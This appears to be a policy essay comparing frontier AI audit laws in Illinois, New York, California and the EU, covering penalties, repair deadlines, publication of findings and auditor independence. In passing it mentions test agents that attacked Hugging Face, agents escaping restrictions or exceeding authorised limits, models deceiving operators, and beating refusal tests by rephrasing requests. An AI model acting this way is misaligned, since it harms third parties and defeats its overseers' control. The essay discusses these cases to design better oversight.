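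California's SB 53 has required frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, but it also does not require an audit. Two other California laws, both signed in September 2026, regulate auditors instead of developers. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by 2029. It also requires auditors to write a report that describes, where appropriate, measures to address each deficiency, but they give the report only to the company, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

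The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not require yearly outside audits either, but it gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101.

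| Law | Who examines the developer | What becomes public | Must the developer fix a fault? | Maximum penalty, and who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | A summary and a redacted report | No duty or deadline | $1m, then $3m per later violation; attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | No required auditor | The framework and reports on new models | No rule on audit findings | $1m, then $3m per later violation; attorney general |
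| California SB 53 | No required auditor | The framework and reports on new models | No rule on audit findings | $1m per violation; attorney general |
| California SB 813 | A designated auditor, if the developer wants one | The criteria for auditors | No | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, for audits of compliance with state law | Details of the auditor | No | Removal of the auditor from the register; state agency |
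| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | No duty to publish the evaluation | Yes, if the Commission requests it, with no fixed deadline | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; Commission |

These laws have almost no enforcement record. New York's Act has not taken effect, and the Illinois audits have not begun. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report that also covers California's rules, mentions no penalty under SB 53, though a short article could leave one out. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Its case against X under the Digital Services Act took two years to produce a fine, so a quick result here would be surprising.

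### The penalty compared with a month's delay

The deterrence formula shows how much these maximum penalties matter. Suppose an auditor finds that the safeguards on a developer's next model are inadequate, and that repairing them would delay the release by a month. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The developer earns $36 billion a year, or $3 billion a month.
- The delay costs it 10% of one month's revenue, or $300 million.
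- The regulator treats the release as a single first violation and imposes the maximum penalty.
- Publicity costs the developer nothing.

A month's delay then costs about $10 million a day. The Illinois maximum of $1 million equals about two and a half hours of delay, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation equals about seven hours. Under the EU Act the maximum is:

3% × $36 billion = $1.08 billion

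The repair costs less than the expected EU penalty if the developer thinks it has more than a 28% chance of paying that penalty ($300 million ÷ $1.08 billion ≈ 0.28). The 10% figure is a guess, so the table includes results for other values.

| Assumed cost of the delay | Illinois, $1m penalty | EU, $1.08bn penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of a month's revenue ($60m) | Too small even if certain | Enough if the chance exceeds 5.6% |
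| 10% of a month's revenue ($300m) | Too small even if certain | Enough if the chance exceeds 28% |
| 50% of a month's revenue ($1.5bn) | Too small even if certain | Too small even if certain |

Illinois's attorney general might count several violations, but would need 101 for the penalties to exceed $300 million. New York's original maximum of $30 million for a repeat violation would have equalled the cost of only three days of delay. Under either state's law, nearly all the pressure to accept a long delay would have to come from publicity, lawsuits or the developer's own judgement. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The low penalties may help explain their support, although they may also have wanted credible audits.

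If the regulator can block a model's release until the developer makes the repair, skipping the repair no longer saves the developer a month. The regulator then does not need a billion-dollar fine, but it must know about the fault before the release.

### Deadlines and conditions on deployment

Illinois gives developers a deadline for publishing an audit but not for acting on it. The Tesla case suggests this is a serious omission. The company gave up the name "Autopilot" only after California's vehicle regulator had set a date for suspending its dealer licence. The Digital Services Act is a milder model because its one-month deadline applies to a plan, not to the repair. A law on frontier audits could combine the two by requiring a plan within a month and a repair by a date that depends on how dangerous the problem is.

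Some faults, however, have no known repair. If a developer does not know how to stop a model from deceiving its operators, for example, a strict deadline could produce a superficial patch. It would make more sense for the early deadline to require a temporary restriction, such as disabling a feature or limiting access, that stays in place until the repair passes a test.

The restriction also needs a credible sanction. Reviews of American government contractors achieved much less once officials imposed fewer sanctions. Illinois and New York already have something like a licence, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers details such as owners, addresses and contacts, and in Illinois the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. A legislature could instead let officials suspend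 the statement when a developer fails to fix a serious finding.

A developer might doubt that any government would suspend a model that millions of people already use. The California regulator faced a similar doubt about acting against Tesla's factory, so it threatened the company's dealer licence instead. For a frontier developer, the equivalent might be the threat of having to delay its next release or withdraw one risky capability. The EU Act allows this kind of gradual escalation, because the Commission can restrict a model without recalling it.

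The conditions should cover training and internal use as well as public release. Agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have prevented the attack. Illinois at least asks developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of internal risks, normally every three months.

### Publishing findings without helping attackers

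Publicity had its clearest effects when it identified an offender and a definite breach, as the Chinese complaints and OSHA's press releases did. There is less evidence that readers acted on Canada's large pollution register or Brazil's full audit reports, which they had to interpret for themselves.

A long redacted report on a developer's website could have as little effect. Illinois requires a summary, but the Act leaves the developer to publish it and does not require the auditor to write it. The auditor or the regulator would be a better author than the developer. A useful notice might state the developer's name, the rule it broke, how serious the breach was, the deadline for repair, and whether the repair had passed a later test.

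The main argument against publishing full audit reports is that attackers can read them too. A report might describe which requests get past a model's protections against helping with biological weapons, or how an agent escaped its restrictions. Other developers might have the same weakness and need time to fix it. This is a good reason to withhold technical details, but not to hide that a breach occurred.

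Redaction is also easy to abuse. The Illinois Act lets the developer remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe each kind of redaction and give the reason. Officials may also see only a redacted report, because the Act gives them access "subject to the redactions permitted", although another clause implies that they may hold an unredacted copy. Since the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports from public records requests, the case for withholding them from the regulator is weak. A report could still leak, which is a reason to let officials read the most dangerous passages on the developer's premises.

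The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a compromise by keeping certain deficiencies confidential if the accounting firm fixes them in time. This rewards repairs, but other firms can't learn from faults that stay confidential. For frontier AI, an official could privately warn other developers of a fault at once, then publish a short notice after the repair deadline, whether or not the affected developer had met it.

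### Auditing the harm and not just the paperwork

The Illinois audit mainly measures whether a developer follows rules it largely wrote itself. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to fail than one that makes specific promises, and an unfavorable audit gives the more specific company a reason to make its promises vaguer. Meta's housing settlement avoided part of this problem by setting numerical targets, but Meta could have met them without reducing the harm.

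A numerical standard for a frontier model could fail in the same way. Suppose the law requires a model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests on a standard test. An attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The model would pass, but a patient attacker would probably still get an answer. A better measure would be how much time and skill the auditors needed to get a complete, usable answer.

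Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure whether an audit has prevented one. Legislators will have to accept indirect measures, such as how often AI agents exceed their authorised limits and how quickly staff notice. They can reduce the risk that companies game these measures by using several and asking auditors to report any dangers the measures miss.

Auditors cannot do this from documents alone, or by rechecking the company's own figures, as the reviewer of Meta's housing advertisements did. Illinois entitles auditors to all "materials reasonably necessary", but does not expressly let them run their own tests on the models. It also lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on site. Such limits protect valuable secrets, but could make it hard for an auditor to document a finding that the developer disputes. The EU Act is stronger here because it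 expressly covers access to the model. According to The Paypers, New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help officials review the frameworks. However, the reporting rules in New York's Act give officials documents, not access to models.

Who selects the auditor also matters. Illinois forbids financial ties between the developer and its auditor and bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still selects the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Regulators could instead assign auditors and bill the developers. There is precedent for such billing, since Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their Acts.

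### Testing again, and keeping the checks going

When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the facial analysis audit, they could show that the products had improved. The Illinois Act requires a new audit each year but does not require the auditor to check whether the developer has fixed the previous year's faults. One added sentence could require this check. The second test should include the original questions, for a fair comparison, and new ones, to detect fixes that work only on the old ones.

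Even so, a year between audits is a long time in this industry. In September 2026 OpenAI had to stop a training run weeks after restarting a delayed one, and an annual audit could have missed both events. Serious findings need a retest within weeks, preferably before the developer resumes the activity that caused the problem.

Improvements may also disappear when supervision stops. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta has kept its housing system running since the settlement was due to expire, whereas companies in the Bangladesh Accord kept renewing their agreements. A statute has no expiry date unless the legislature adds one, so it should protect improvements better than a settlement does.

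But the American state laws may not last. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December that a federal bill, the Frontier AI Act, would override state laws for three years. A Utah legislator objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", while a technology industry representative argued that companies need one national standard. President Trump has also issued an order that creates obstacles for states that regulate AI in certain ways and reduces their funding, according to *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (Goodwin, 2026).

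A national law could be stronger than the state laws. Tam's *United States* describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, though Congress had passed none of them by late November 2026. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of state rules only if the federal rules include substantially equivalent audits. Congress could still override that condition. If it replaced the state laws with only a duty to publish documents, the first mandatory frontier audits could be cancelled before any took place.

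Some safeguards, such as permanent records of what agents do, would outlast any particular regulator. A later auditor could use those records to compare the agents' behaviour before and after supervision ended. Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years after that, but the report includes only what one auditor noticed.

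### Whether penalties make developers hide faults

Critics of stronger penalties worry that developers will hide their faults or give auditors less to examine, much as some employers in New York City declined to publish their audits. A hypothetical example shows when hiding a fault would save a developer money. Suppose a repair costs $20 million, and the penalty is $30 million if the developer reports the fault but $100 million if officials discover that it hid the fault. Officials have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden fault, and if they do, the developer must also repair it.

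| | Reporting the fault | Hiding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for every fault | $20m + $30m = $50m | 30% × ($100m + $20m) = $36m |
| No penalty if the developer reports and repairs the fault | $20m | $36m |

In the first row, hiding a problem is cheaper than reporting it, even though the penalty for hiding is more than three times as high. Waiving the penalty for developers that promptly report and repair the problem makes reporting cheaper. However, a developer may take less care if it expects forgiveness. Research on self-policing by American polluters suggests limiting the waiver to companies with good records.

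The Illinois Act contains no such waiver, though it ties the amount of a penalty to the severity of the violation. It also makes problems harder to hide by protecting employees who report dangers or breaches to officials. California protects them too, and lets them sue an employer that retaliates, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. These protections raise the chance of discovery, which helps more than a higher penalty when the state's maximum penalty is small.

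A statute can also stop a developer from choosing a narrow audit. SB 315 fixes the subject of the audit, so a developer cannot exclude an awkward topic from the auditor's contract, as HireVue could when it defined its own audit. But the developer can still write a narrow framework, so minimum standards for what frameworks must contain would do more than a longer list of duties for auditors.

### Private auditors and graded assurance

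Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing and propose four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A bank or an insurer could then demand a higher level than a company that uses the same model to summarise meetings.

This approach suits an industry with few experienced auditors. Illinois's start date leaves about a year and a half to train them and develop methods, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that a register would be premature while auditing lacks objective standards, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The objection has some merit, since a law that requires audits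 before anyone can do them well may produce certificates of little value. But auditors have little reason to invest in expertise if no developer has to hire them.

An earlier draft of SB 813 came closer to graded assurance. It included audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance, according to a report by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law contains no advanced standard, and the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. Voluntary participation can fall quickly, as it did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

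Customers may also misread the grades. An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the developer is, so a company could advertise a high level even if the audit had found serious faults. To prevent this, the auditor could publish the level only alongside the number of serious findings that have not been fixed.

Private auditing can be combined with public enforcement. Congress could have a public board inspect AI auditors, much as one inspects accounting firms. DLA Piper (2026) also describes a proposal for the federal government to license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has asked its officials to study the idea. Auditors could then lose their licence for ignoring an obvious fault, but somebody would still need the power to make the developer repair it.

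### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Some people think mandatory audits with penalties are unnecessary because a developer that causes serious harm will lose customers, investors and lawsuits. This is plausible for faults that affect paying customers, because businesses can move to a rival model and a jury can award far more than the Illinois maximum, as the Florida verdict against Tesla showed. Investors are paying attention too. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November 2026, almost a third of its filing concerned risks, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Unlike audits, liability also covers faults that no auditor thought to look for.

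The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon might never have bought anything from the developer, and companies seem to lose little reputation when they harm people who aren't their customers. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. If the damage exceeded everything the developer owned, a lawsuit could not make it pay for all the harm, and compensation would come too late for anyone who had died.

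Illinois and New York do not let private citizens sue for breaches of their frontier AI Acts, but they leave other legal claims intact. A published audit could strengthen those claims by proving that the developer knew about a fault and did not fix it. This risk gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the report vague, so a law that relies on liability needs auditors who can record their findings without the developer's approval.
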